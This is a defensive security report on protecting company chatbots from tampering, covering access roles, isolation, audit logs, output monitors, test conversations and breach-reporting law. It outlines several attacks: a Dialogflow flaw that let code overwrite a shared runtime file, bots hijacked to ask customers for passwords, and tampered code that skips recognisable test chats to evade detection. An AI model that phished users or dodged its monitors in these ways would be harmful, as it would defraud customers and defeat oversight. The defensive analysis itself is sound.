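### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have measured how many customers would type a real account password into a company's own chat. The obstacle is partly ethical, since researchers shouldn't trick people into revealing passwords that protect their money or their email.

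*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment that protected volunteers by using invented secrets. The volunteers played employees of a company, and AI voice bots phoned them to try to extract the secrets. The researchers recruited several groups and gave each one more warnings than the last to test whether warnings helped. However, people may guard an invented secret less carefully than their own.

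A phone company could get closer to real conditions by working with a university. It might recruit customers for a long study of its service and give each of them a separate account with £20 of credit to spend, protected by a password they don't use elsewhere. They would then have something to lose, but not much. Some weeks later, when they used the company's normal chat to ask about the credit, the researchers would assign them at random to one of four groups:

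- One group would have an ordinary conversation, to show how often people report a chatbot that has done nothing wrong.
- Another would get a request for their password partway through the chat.
- A third would get the same request, but the company would have told them weeks earlier that its chatbot never asks for passwords.
- The last would get the request by email, to show whether the genuine chat window makes people more trusting.

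The software would check whether each password was correct and delete it at once, and the researchers would explain the experiment to participants afterwards. They would need about 300 people in each group, or 1,200 in all, to distinguish reliably between, say, 20% and 30% of people giving up their password. That is twice as many people as completed Zhan's trial.

The researchers should also count how many people report the bot's request for their password to the company, and how quickly. A customer who refuses the request protects only her own account, but if she also reports it, the company can stop the bot before it asks the next customer.

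## Limiting what one developer account can do

Some customers will comply with a tampered chatbot, so a company should limit how many of them one stolen login can reach. Suppose the phone company now runs 12 agents on Google's cloud, three for each of four teams. The sales team's agents handle sales, upgrades and finding a shop. The accounts team's agents handle billing, payments and SIM replacement, and the technical team's handle broadband faults, handset help and outages. The internal team has an IT helpdesk agent, one for holiday requests and one for field engineers. All 12 are in one project, and most developers can edit any of them.

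### The reach of one account

Assume each agent has 500 conversations a day, each with a different person, and nobody notices the tampering for 14 days. An intruder who can edit one agent reaches 7,000 conversations (500 × 14), while one who can edit all 12 reaches 84,000. If 2% of users type in their password when the bot asks, the intruder gets 140 passwords from one agent or 1,680 from all of them.

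These figures are all invented, and the 2% is the least certain because nobody has measured it. The twelvefold difference doesn't depend on that rate, but it holds only if the agents are equally busy. If the billing agent handled half of the company's 6,000 daily conversations, an intruder confined to that agent would still reach 42,000 people and get 840 passwords.

Restricting which agents an account can access also gives the company more time to respond. If an intruder had access to all 12 agents, the company would have to stop the attack within 28 hours to limit it to 7,000 conversations.

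The exposure is much greater for stored conversations. If the phone company keeps them for Google's default of 365 days, an account that can read every agent's history can read almost 2.2 million conversations on its first day, without deceiving anyone. Keeping them for 30 days would reduce that to 180,000, but staff would have no transcript when a customer complains about something the bot said more than 30 days earlier.

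### Edit rights for one agent

The phone company can start by replacing project-wide roles with roles on a single agent. An intruder who has the shop finder developer's login then can't open the billing agent's instructions. For a related product that answers questions about company data, Google Cloud's *Conversational Analytics API access control with IAM* recommends granting roles on individual agents and keeping project-level roles for administrators.

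The main drawback of narrow roles is the time administrators spend assigning them. According to Google Cloud, only someone with a powerful project role can assign them in the Dialogflow console, so developers who change teams have to wait for one of a few people. They will be tempted to ask for a broad role and keep it.

A narrow role limits what an account can edit, but it does not fully limit what the edited agent can then do. It would not have stopped Rogue Agent, and two other Dialogflow flaws let people with limited editing rights use the project's service account. Google has fixed all three.

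Google's newer CX Agent Studio has a different kind of gap. Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* gives a condition that limits someone to one agent application, but the condition also covers some resources shared across the project, such as routes and data stores. Someone with the full administrator role on one application could presumably still change the shared routes, though the narrower agent editor role doesn't include that permission.

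The agent editor role lets its holder read conversations, so a copywriter who only corrects greetings could read what customers have typed. Google tells customers to include access to conversations in custom roles too, which is hard to reconcile with least privilege. A company that follows this instruction has to rely on redaction and short storage periods to limit what an attacker can read with an editor's stolen login.

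### Why a right to add code is a right to deploy software

A developer who adds Python to an agent is deploying code that the agent will run. The company should therefore give this permission only to people it would trust to release software, and put their code through the same checks as any other release.

Dialogflow made it difficult to limit what one developer account could do because a single permission covered both a playbook's text and its code. CX Agent Studio has separate permissions for changing an agent's instructions and its callbacks, which are pieces of code that run at set points in a conversation. But the predefined agent editor role includes both, so the phone company would need a custom role for its copywriters that leaves out the callback permission.

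Unit 42 recommends deploying an agent with the same rigour as new production code, including checking its permissions and running a controlled security test. At the phone company, developers would keep the agent's code in a repository, where colleagues could read it and automated tests could run. A release system would then publish the approved version, and nobody would edit a live agent's code directly. With this process, a fix that took five minutes in a web console might take an afternoon.

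The release system needs its own edit rights, which makes it worth attacking. SpecterOps explains this problem with the "clean source principle", which says that everything a system depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. If the phone company's release system runs instructions stored on GitHub, anyone who can change those instructions may be able to change the agents. The company would have to protect its GitHub accounts as carefully as its Google logins.

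Companies also have to keep checking what each permission allows, because new features can change it. A company that had sorted its staff into writers and programmers in 2024 would have had to sort them again when Google added Code Blocks.

### Separate projects for sensitive agents

Careful permissions and code review can't fix weak isolation inside the provider's runtime. As Varonis notes, customers had no control over the environment that ran Code Blocks. Only Google could make that environment's files read-only or give each agent its own container.

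Customers could, however, choose which agents shared a project. Rogue Agent could not cross between projects, so an agent alone in its project would have been safe from attacks through other agents even before the fix.

The phone company could give its billing, payments, SIM replacement and IT helpdesk agents a project each, and group the other eight by team in three more. If a similar flaw appeared, an intruder who got in through the shop finder could reach only the sales team's three agents. On the earlier assumptions, the intruder could get 21,000 conversations and 420 passwords, a quarter of what they could get with all 12 agents in one project.

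The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends separating high-risk agents into distinct domains and giving agents no permission to alter logs. Five other security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, co-wrote the guidance.

Twelve projects would separate the agents completely, but each project has its own roles, security settings and network rules, and somebody has to keep them up to date. A neglected project with an old test agent could be more dangerous than a shared project that people maintain. Seven seems a reasonable compromise for a company of this size, though a company that sets up its projects automatically could maintain 12.

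Separate projects give little protection if the same developers can edit all of them, or if an administrator grants a role at a higher level of the company's cloud account, where it applies to every project. They also wouldn't help against a theft like the one at Salesloft, where the supplier held the credentials.

### Whose permissions should an agent use?

Each agent should have its own service account. The shop finder's account can then look up addresses and opening hours, but the billing system refuses its requests.

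The phone company would then have 12 service accounts to maintain instead of one. The extra work is wasted if each account has broad permissions, as AgentCore's default roles did. On Vertex AI, the company would have to replace Google's default account with a custom one.

Published guidance differs on whose permissions an agent should use when it acts for somebody. The six agencies want every agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys, listed in a register, and want systems to refuse any agent that isn't on it. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software security risks, recommends in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that an agent acting for a user do so with that user's permissions, and only the minimum necessary.

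If the billing agent relies only on its own identity, it needs permission to read every customer's bill, and an intruder who controlled it could read them all without waiting for anyone to start a chat. If the agent has to present the signed-in customer's access token, the billing system returns only that customer's bill, so the intruder is limited to customers who use the chat during the attack.

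Running the IT helpdesk bot with the user's permissions may be the more dangerous choice. A senior administrator who asks it about a broken printer might give it far more access than it needs. AgentForger, the forged ChatGPT agent, was harmful because it could act through an employee's accounts.

The phone company can use the agent's identity to determine which systems the agent may call, and the customer's token to determine whose record it may see. The billing system itself should check both. OWASP warns against letting a language model decide whether an action is allowed, and an intruder's code may bypass the model.

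*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate OWASP list for agents in December 2025. The list includes the abuse of identities and privileges, and its advice is closer to the agencies'. Descope, which sells login software, quotes it as recommending an identity for each agent and short-lived tokens for each task. So the guidance is less contradictory than it first appears, though a developer who read only one of these documents could easily build just half of the design.

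OWASP ranked "excessive agency", which means giving agents too much power, sixth among the risks of language model applications in 2025 and third in its 2026 list, SC Media reported.

### Short-lived and narrow access tokens

SpecterOps distinguishes credentials used to log in, such as passwords, from those issued after a successful login, such as access tokens. Someone who steals a token can usually avoid the second check that a password thief may face, because the rightful owner has already passed it.

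The agencies therefore recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends. If a token lasts an hour, a thief who finds it in last month's log can't use it. But tokens need constant renewal, which adds another way for the agent to fail, and an old billing system may accept only a permanent password.

Limiting what the Drift token could do would have helped more than making it expire sooner. The intruders needed only minutes to copy Cloudflare's support cases, so a token that expired after an hour would still have given them enough time. If the token had allowed Drift only to add new sales enquiries, the intruders could not have used it to read support cases.

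Token expiry also does little against an intruder who still controls the agent, since the agent gets a new token whenever it needs one. The company has to assume that the intruder can use every token the agent receives, and give each one as few permissions as possible.

### Closing outbound network access

An intruder's code normally has to send stolen conversations to an outside server. The phone company can stop this by allowing outgoing connections from its agents only to a short list of addresses, such as its own billing system. This can also prevent malicious code from downloading more code. In the Rogue Agent demonstration, the Code Block downloaded its replacement file from a public storage area on Google's cloud.

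The list of allowed connections has to name the company's own storage areas. A rule that allowed all of Google's storage service would have let the download through, because the researchers' file was on the same service. Developers will find this annoying, since every new connection needs an entry, and a missing entry can look like a fault in the agent.

Blocking outgoing connections works only where the platform enforces the block, and Google's Code Blocks ran outside the network perimeter of the companies using them. An intruder may also not need an outgoing connection. If a customer types her password into the chat, the platform may store it with the rest of the conversation, and an intruder can read it there if the stolen login gives access to the chat history. The tampered bot could also give her a link to a fake website. Her own browser would open it, so the agent's network rules wouldn't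 apply.

### Old accounts and developers' logins

The old accounts at Paradox.ai and Klue show why the phone company should delete any account that nobody needs. On Dialogflow, an administrator can set an expiry date when granting an agent role. A contractor hired until the end of March would then lose access without anyone having to remember to remove it. Occasionally, someone will be unable to fix an urgent fault because their role has just expired.

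Developers can protect the accounts they use daily from phishing by logging in with a passkey or a hardware security key. The device creates two matching keys for one website. It keeps the private key, or stores it in a password manager, and gives the public key to the site. At each login, the site sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The browser won't use the key on any other site, so a fake Google login page receives nothing that would work on the real one.

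Every developer needs a spare key or a second device, and the company needs a way to let people back in when they lose both. That procedure becomes the weak point if an intruder can get a reset by phoning the helpdesk and pretending to be a developer. A reset should be at least as hard to get as the original key.

A passkey protects only the login itself. Malware on the developer's computer can steal the login cookie afterwards, as it did at Paradox.ai, and a GitHub personal access token can work without a login. The phone company could ban permanent tokens and require the passkey again whenever someone publishes a change. If the platform or the release system enforced that check, a thief with only the cookie could look around but not change a live agent.

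### A second person's approval

Even with all these limits, a thief who takes over the billing developer's session may be able to change the billing agent. If another developer has to approve each change first, the thief needs to fool or compromise two people.

Code review would have been useful even against Rogue Agent. The attack had to begin with a Code Block that overwrote a system file, and a reviewer who could read Python would have had good reason to ask why a shop-finding bot needed to do that.

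Approval has to be a technical requirement, because xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt and somebody got around it. The phone company's developers should be able to propose changes but not publish them. CX Agent Studio partly supports this. Its agent editor role can't deploy, and a separate deployment editor role can put a particular version into service but can't change an agent's instructions or code. However, Google lets one person hold both roles, and its full administrator role includes both sets of permissions. The company has to separate these permissions itself and make sure that its website uses a fixed, approved version of each agent.

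The reviewer also needs to see the agent's connections and, as Grok's July 2025 failure showed, the complete prompt the model will receive.

If each of the 12 agents has five changes a week and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewers would spend 15 hours a week, or about two working days across all the teams. Most companies could spare that time, but the delays might bother them more. If the billing bot starts quoting wrong prices at night, someone has to be able to switch it off or restore the last approved version without waiting for a colleague. Neither action introduces new text or code, so letting one person do either is fairly safe.

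Reviewers get bored, and after approving 50 corrections to opening hours they may not read the next change properly. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list a related danger, in which an AI system's confident, polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. A reviewer should therefore read the change itself, especially if an AI model has written the summary. Approval also doesn't cover changes that can alter the bot's answers without passing through the release system, such as an edited help article.

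Published guidance on this is thin. The six agencies want a person to approve an agent's high-impact actions, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. OpenAI's builder broke that rule when it turned off the forged agent's approvals on request. But the agencies' document does not require a second person to approve a developer's edits to an agent. A list of controls from LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, comes closer. It requires version control for an agent's instructions and human approval for any change to the agent's goals. A thief could make the agent ask for passwords without changing its stated goal, so the phone company should require human approval for every edit.

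### Signing in outside the chat

Nadia, the phone company's customer, typed her password into the chat because it seemed a normal place to log in. The company can make that unusual by having customers sign in on its website, outside the chat window. The website checks who Nadia is and gives the chat a short-lived token, which lets the agent look up her bill without receiving her password. If her session expires, the website shows its usual login page without involving the bot.

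The company can then truthfully tell customers that its chat never asks for a password. Customers will only believe this if no genuine agent asks for one, so all 12 agents have to change, including the IT helpdesk.

A tampered bot could still ask customers for their login details, and some would answer. A customer who signs in with a passkey has no password to type. They unlock their phone with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone uses a private key to sign a random number from the website. The customer never sees the key, so they can't copy it into a chat. A one-time code sent by text message lacks this protection because the customer can read it and type it wherever the bot tells them to.

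Passkeys lose much of their value if the account keeps a password as a backup, because a compromised bot could say that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password instead. But a customer who has lost her phone needs some way back into her account, and she is quite likely to ask the chatbot for help. The company could have her recover the account in a shop, with identification, or through a second device that she registered earlier. Both are slower than using a password, and some customers will complain.

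Callers to a voice assistant can't easily sign in on a web page, so the company could send a confirmation request to its app on the caller's phone. It may have to keep asking callers without the app for a date of birth, and those customers remain easier to deceive.

### What a tampered bot could still ask for

Even if Nadia has no password with the phone company, the bot could ask for her email password, her date of birth, her card number to "settle" an unpaid bill, or a code that her bank has just sent her. It could also send her to a fake payment page.

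The company can shorten this list by moving more sensitive steps out of the chat. If customers enter card details only on the payment page, and the website has already established who they are, a genuine agent doesn't need to ask for a card number or a date of birth. The company can then add both to the things its chat never asks for. A compromised bot could still ask for a customer's email password, but no phone company has a good reason to request one.

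Once Nadia has signed in, a tampered SIM replacement agent might, without asking her anything, order a new SIM for her number and have it sent to the attacker, who would then receive the codes her bank sends by text. The phone company should make her confirm the order with her passkey, on a page that shows the delivery address. OWASP's guidance allows the approval step to be built into the system that carries out the action. The address on the page has to come from the SIM ordering system, because an intruder could change anything the agent wrote.

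The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simpler ways of doing the same job. OWASP is less strict. It accepts that agents will take some high-impact actions, but asks that a person approve them first.

The agencies' advice seems right for SIM replacement, because customers rarely need a new SIM and an ordinary web form can take the order. Billing is harder, because many people probably open the chat to ask about their bills. If the company removed the billing agent, many of them would phone instead and give their account details to a member of staff, whose login an intruder could also steal.

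## Detecting a tampered chatbot and responding to it

Some intruders will get past these limits, and the phone company must then notice that its billing bot has changed. Evidence could turn up in the developers' login records, the bot's edit history, the runtime, outgoing network traffic, the bot's messages, or complaints from customers and banks. Probably nobody at the company sees all of it, since the security team may read the logs without ever opening a chat, and the customer service staff who hear the complaints can't open the logs.

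### Login records and the log of edits

Google Cloud keeps its login logs for 400 days, so the security team could search them for unusual logins, such as one from another country at 3 a.m. by a developer who normally works office hours in Leeds. This search won't catch a dishonest employee at their usual desk, and it may miss an attacker using a stolen login cookie.

The easiest place to look for edits is the agent's change history in the Dialogflow console. According to Google Cloud's *Change history*, it records every change to the agent, who made it and when, and compares the agent before and after. But each entry identifies the person only by email address. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists no field for the network address they used, so an intruder's edit made through the developer's account looks the same as the developer's own.

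The cloud audit log does include that address, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. The Hacker News places playbook updates in the log's DATA_WRITE category, and Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says this category is normally off until an administrator turns it on. Google leaves it off because these logs can get very large, and the customer may have to pay for the extra logging.

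This is easy to miss because another category, Admin Activity, can't be turned off. A security team that saw those entries, with their full record of who changed the developers' roles, could reasonably think it was recording everything, even if it had no audit log of who changed the bot.

Even with the category turned on, Google keeps these entries for only 30 days unless the customer chooses a longer period. Varonis published its report on Rogue Agent on 7 July 2026. If a company had the log on with the default retention period and checked it that day, it would have found entries back to about 7 June, which leaves out almost all of the time the flaw may have existed. The change history might go back further, but Google's guide gives no retention period for it.

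The phone company should turn the log on for its whole organisation so that an administrator of a single project can't turn it off. That administrator could still exempt particular accounts, but changes to the logging settings are themselves logged. Permiso, a security firm, considers the removal of audit logging an important warning sign and describes the log entry that the removal creates. The company can set an alert for that entry and for new exemptions.

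The company also has to decide who reads the logs. Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging field definitions*, a guide for Dialogflow customers, calls for both the project owner and Private Logs Viewer roles, but according to Google's general guide, Private Logs Viewer is enough. That role alone is worth trying, because a project owner can edit every agent, and the person checking the edits shouldn't have that power.

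### The checks Varonis recommends

Varonis advises customers to check past playbook updates for accounts that rarely make them, unusual network addresses and odd times of day. Suppose the log shows that the contractor updated the shop finder's playbook at 3:10 a.m. on a Sunday, from an unfamiliar address, and again at 3:14. He may have been fixing an urgent fault while on holiday. The security team can phone him and check the change history to see what changed in those four minutes. Google's guide is unclear on whether the history's comparison of versions includes Code Blocks. If it does, it would show code that somebody added and then quickly removed.

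The next check is for failed requests. When a Code Block crashes, the log sometimes includes its error message, which may reveal what the code was trying to do. Varonis' researchers, for example, deliberately caused an error to display the Google credentials they had obtained. But their search uses a field found only in audit log entries, so it presumably finds nothing if the company never turned on the right category of audit log.

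Finally, Varonis recommends opening every playbook of every agent and confirming that somebody approved each Code Block. For the phone company's 12 agents, this might take a day. Varonis admits that this check would catch only a "sloppy attacker", because a careful one would have removed the evidence.

### Why a clean console did not prove a clean runtime

After replacing Google's file, a Rogue Agent attacker could have restored the original Code Block. The altered file would have kept running, but the console would have looked normal because it shows developers' saved settings, not the runtime's files.

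Only Google could have compared the file in the running container with its own original. Google may also have had records of when each container started and stopped, and which outside addresses it contacted. The altered file might have been gone by the time anyone investigated months later, so the connection records would probably have been the best evidence.

As a customer, the phone company can't inspect any of this, but it could ask Google whether it examined the containers for this particular project, which outside addresses they contacted, and how far back its records go. The answers would be more useful than a general statement that no customer seems to have been harmed. A contractual right to them would be better still, though a small customer is unlikely to get one from Google.

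Google Cloud's *Access Transparency* describes logs of Google employees' access. These logs could help if the company suspected someone at Google, but they don't record what a customer's code did.

### Traffic to outside servers

An attacker who steals conversations has to send them somewhere, so the company can look for a new destination. If the phone company ran a bot on its own network, its firewall could record every outside address the bot contacted, and a new one would stand out. On Dialogflow, a redirected webhook should appear in the change history. If the company has a data perimeter, Google also logs each request it refuses for breaking the perimeter's rules, and this logging is on by default.

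None of that would have helped with Rogue Agent, because the Code Blocks ran outside both the company's network and its perimeter.

If a supplier runs the bot, the evidence may be in the systems the bot can read. After the Drift thefts, Larsen and colleagues told customers to check Salesforce's logs for unusual activity by the account Drift used, and to search for connections from Tor, a network that hides where its users are. To do this well, a company has to know what activity is normal. If its chatbot usually opens 200 customer records a day, 50,000 in an hour is obviously wrong, but an extra 20 probably won't attract attention.

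### A monitor between the bot and the customer

The phone company can put a separate monitoring program between the agent platform and the customer to check each message after all the agent's code has run. If a message asks for a password or a one-time code, the monitor blocks it, shows the customer a short notice and alerts the security team. This would have stopped the false login request that Nadia saw, provided the monitor ran on a server that the attacker's code couldn't change. People who edit the bot should not have permission to edit the monitor.

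The company would probably have to replace Google's chat window with its own and route the messages through its own server. That server would then handle every conversation, so it would need protection too.

Some genuine agents will mention passwords even if none of them asks for one. A monitor that looks only for the word "password" would block harmless messages such as "We will never ask for your password" and "You can change your password on the account page."

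Suppose, for illustration, that the 12 agents send 60,000 messages a day and the monitor wrongly blocks one in 1,000. Sixty customers a day would have their chats interrupted, and on most days every alert would be false. If an intruder made the billing agent ask ten customers a day for their passwords, and the monitor caught all ten, one alert in seven would be real. Staff who had dismissed 60 false alarms a day for a year could easily dismiss the ten real ones too.

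Grouping similar alerts would help. Jen Golbeck noticed that Grok's replies about South Africa were nearly identical, and a hijacked bot may well repeat itself too. If a sentence that no agent had used before appeared in ten chats in one day, the monitor could put it at the top of the list.

The monitor could also block links to any address that isn't on the company's approved list, which would deal with most fake login pages. It could still miss questions that a real billing agent might ask, unusually worded requests, and requests in another language. It can't catch an attacker who silently copies what customers type, because the bot's messages would be normal.

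Some monitoring products check messages only after the customer has received them. Openlayer, for example, works from a stored copy of Dialogflow's logs. Such a product is easier to add because it doesn't stand between the bot and the customer. The billing agent has 500 chats a day, so if the product checked every 15 minutes, about five customers would start a chat between checks.

For this to work, the company has to turn on conversation logging for each agent, since Google Cloud's *Cloud logging* describes it as optional. Google logs at most 500 turns of a conversation, which is plenty for a billing question. A company worried about Rogue Agent could also search its old logs for messages in which the bot asked for a password. The logs would presumably include forced replies, since these went out through Dialogflow like any other reply.

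### Test conversations

The phone company can also have a program chat with its bots as a customer would and check whether any asks for a password. If tampering affects a share *p* of chats at random, one test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. So at least one test catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

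A company that tests its chatbot every half hour runs 48 tests a day. If the tampering affects 5% of chats, a day's tests have about a 91% chance of catching it. If it affects 1%, the chance falls to 38%, and the company would need 230 tests, or nearly five days' worth, to get above 90%.

This is less bad than it looks, because an attacker who affects fewer chats also deceives fewer people. The billing agent has about ten real chats for every test. If the attacker affects 5% of chats, catching the tampering takes 20 tests on average. About 208 customers use the chat in that time, and about ten of them see the false request. At 1%, it takes 100 tests, or just over two days. About 1,040 customers use the chat in that time, and again about ten see the request. The number of customers who see the request before the first catch therefore depends mainly on the number of real chats per test. The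 company would have to test each agent separately, and testing all 12 would add 576 chats a day, almost a tenth of its normal traffic.

The calculation fails if the attacker can recognise the tests. In the Rogue Agent demonstration, the attacker's code could read the conversation and the session details. If every test came from the same account, on the hour, with the same question about opening hours, the code could skip those chats, and the tests would find nothing however many were run. The tests therefore need to resemble real customers' chats, with varied questions and accounts that have bills and a history. The bot's developers shouldn't know which accounts are used for testing. Tests would also probably miss an attacker who targeted only a few chosen customers, because the affected chats wouldn't be selected at random.

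Test accounts can also help detect silent copying. The program could type a made-up password into the chat, as careless customers sometimes do with real ones, and use it nowhere else. If somebody later tried to log in with it, the company would know that the chat had leaked, much as one mistyped expiry date helped Monzo trace card fraud to Ticketmaster. A lack of login attempts would prove very little, because a thief might copy the password and never try it.

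### Complaints from customers and banks

Customers see exactly what the bot sends them, but judging by Lit's and Ryu's experiments, few will report it. If one in 100 people who saw the false request complained, the company would first hear about it after an average of 100 people had seen it, whereas the tests would detect it after about ten had.

The company can give customers a way to report the bot that doesn't go through the bot, such as a link on the page around the chat window. It also has to tell its customer service staff how to handle these reports. Otherwise, they may mistake a question like "why did your chat want my password?" for a request to reset a password.

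Banks can find a pattern of fraud that no single customer can see, as they did with Ticketmaster, but only after thieves have used the stolen cards. They can't detect stolen phone company passwords this way.

### What to do first

Once the company has good reason to think someone has tampered with the billing bot, it should take the bot offline, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what happened. The simplest way is to remove the chat window from the website and show a phone number instead. Staff should also disconnect the bot from any other channels it uses, such as the phone line, but they shouldn't delete it, because they will need it as evidence. If other bots share its runtime, they should go offline too.

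Taking the bot offline may destroy evidence, because containers without traffic may stop, and any altered files would be lost. If the company ran the bot on its own server, it could copy the memory first, but on Dialogflow it can only contact Google at once and ask it to preserve what it has. Even so, leaving the bot running to save evidence would be hard to justify while customers were typing in their passwords.

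The company should next copy the audit logs, change history and conversations to storage that the suspected account can't reach. With a 30-day limit, some entries may be due to disappear that night. Google lets customers lock a log store they have created so nobody can delete it early. The copied conversations may contain customers' passwords, so very few people should be able to open them.

Then the company should cut off the intruder's access. It should suspend the developer's account and end its open sessions, since changing the password alone may not cancel a stolen cookie or GitHub token. It should also replace every credential the bot could use, including those for webhooks and business systems. After the Drift thefts, Google cancelled the affected email tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace while it investigated. Larsen and colleagues also told customers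 to search their own records for passwords and keys the thieves might have read, and to replace them.

The company can then rebuild the bot from a copy it trusts. According to Google Cloud's *Agent backup*, Dialogflow periodically saves a complete copy of any agent that has changed, and restoring one overwrites the whole agent. The newest backup may well include the intruder's edit, so the company needs one from before the first suspicious change. People can delete backups in the console, so it is safer to keep the approved version elsewhere too.

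A backup restores the agent but not the runtime. While the Rogue Agent flaw existed, a company could have restored every agent correctly and still had the attacker's file running in the runtime. Rebuilding in a new project would presumably have avoided this, because agents shared a runtime only within a project.

Finally, the company has to warn the affected customers and reset what they disclosed, which it can start doing before the rebuild is finished. If the stored chats show that Nadia typed her account password on Tuesday, the company can cancel it within minutes of finding it. If she also disclosed her email password or card number, she has to change that password herself, and her bank has to replace the card. Her date of birth can't be changed, so the company can only warn her that a scammer may use it.

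The phone company's warning will look a lot like phishing, because it arrives unexpectedly and asks the customer to change her password. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports a survey for Exclaimer, an email company, in which 46% of 1,000 UK adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer advises companies to set up trusted channels in advance and give people an independent way to check a warning. The phone company could leave links out of the email and ask customers to open its website themselves, where the same notice would appear on the front page.

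### Legal deadlines in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's GDPR, a company must report a breach of personal data to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, as Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* explains. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

The UK version of the law has the same deadline and is enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which fined Ticketmaster. According to the ICO's *Personal data breaches*, a company must also tell affected people without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The EU has the same rule. Stolen passwords or card numbers would usually be serious enough to require this.

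A phone company that became aware of a breach at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday would therefore have until 10 a.m. on Friday to report it. By then it would probably not know how the intruder got in or how many customers replied to the bot. The ICO accepts reports in instalments, so the first can be short.

The EU may relax its breach-reporting rules. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, backed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring companies to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before talks could begin, so the 72-hour deadline still applies. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) thought the extra day would make very little difference to most companies, because first reports would have to be high-level anyway. The higher threshold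 could matter more. A company whose bot had leaked only questions about opening hours might no longer need to report the leak, though it would still have to report a theft of passwords.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would speed up incident reporting for some technology suppliers. They would have to give a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and tell customers likely to have been harmed. The bill would also cover serious incidents that haven't interrupted the service, which is relevant to tampered chatbots because they may keep answering questions normally. The bill is not yet law and is due back in the House of Lords on 7 December 2026.

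According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the bill would extend UK cyber rules, which already cover cloud companies, to medium and large managed service providers, and let regulators designate other suppliers as critical. A chatbot supplier might be in one of these categories, depending on its size and how it provides the bot.

For now, a supplier that handles personal data for a client must tell the client about a breach without undue delay, according to *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland. The law doesn't set a deadline in hours. The guide advises companies to put their reporting requirements in the contract. The phone company could ask for notice within 24 hours and the name of someone to call at night.
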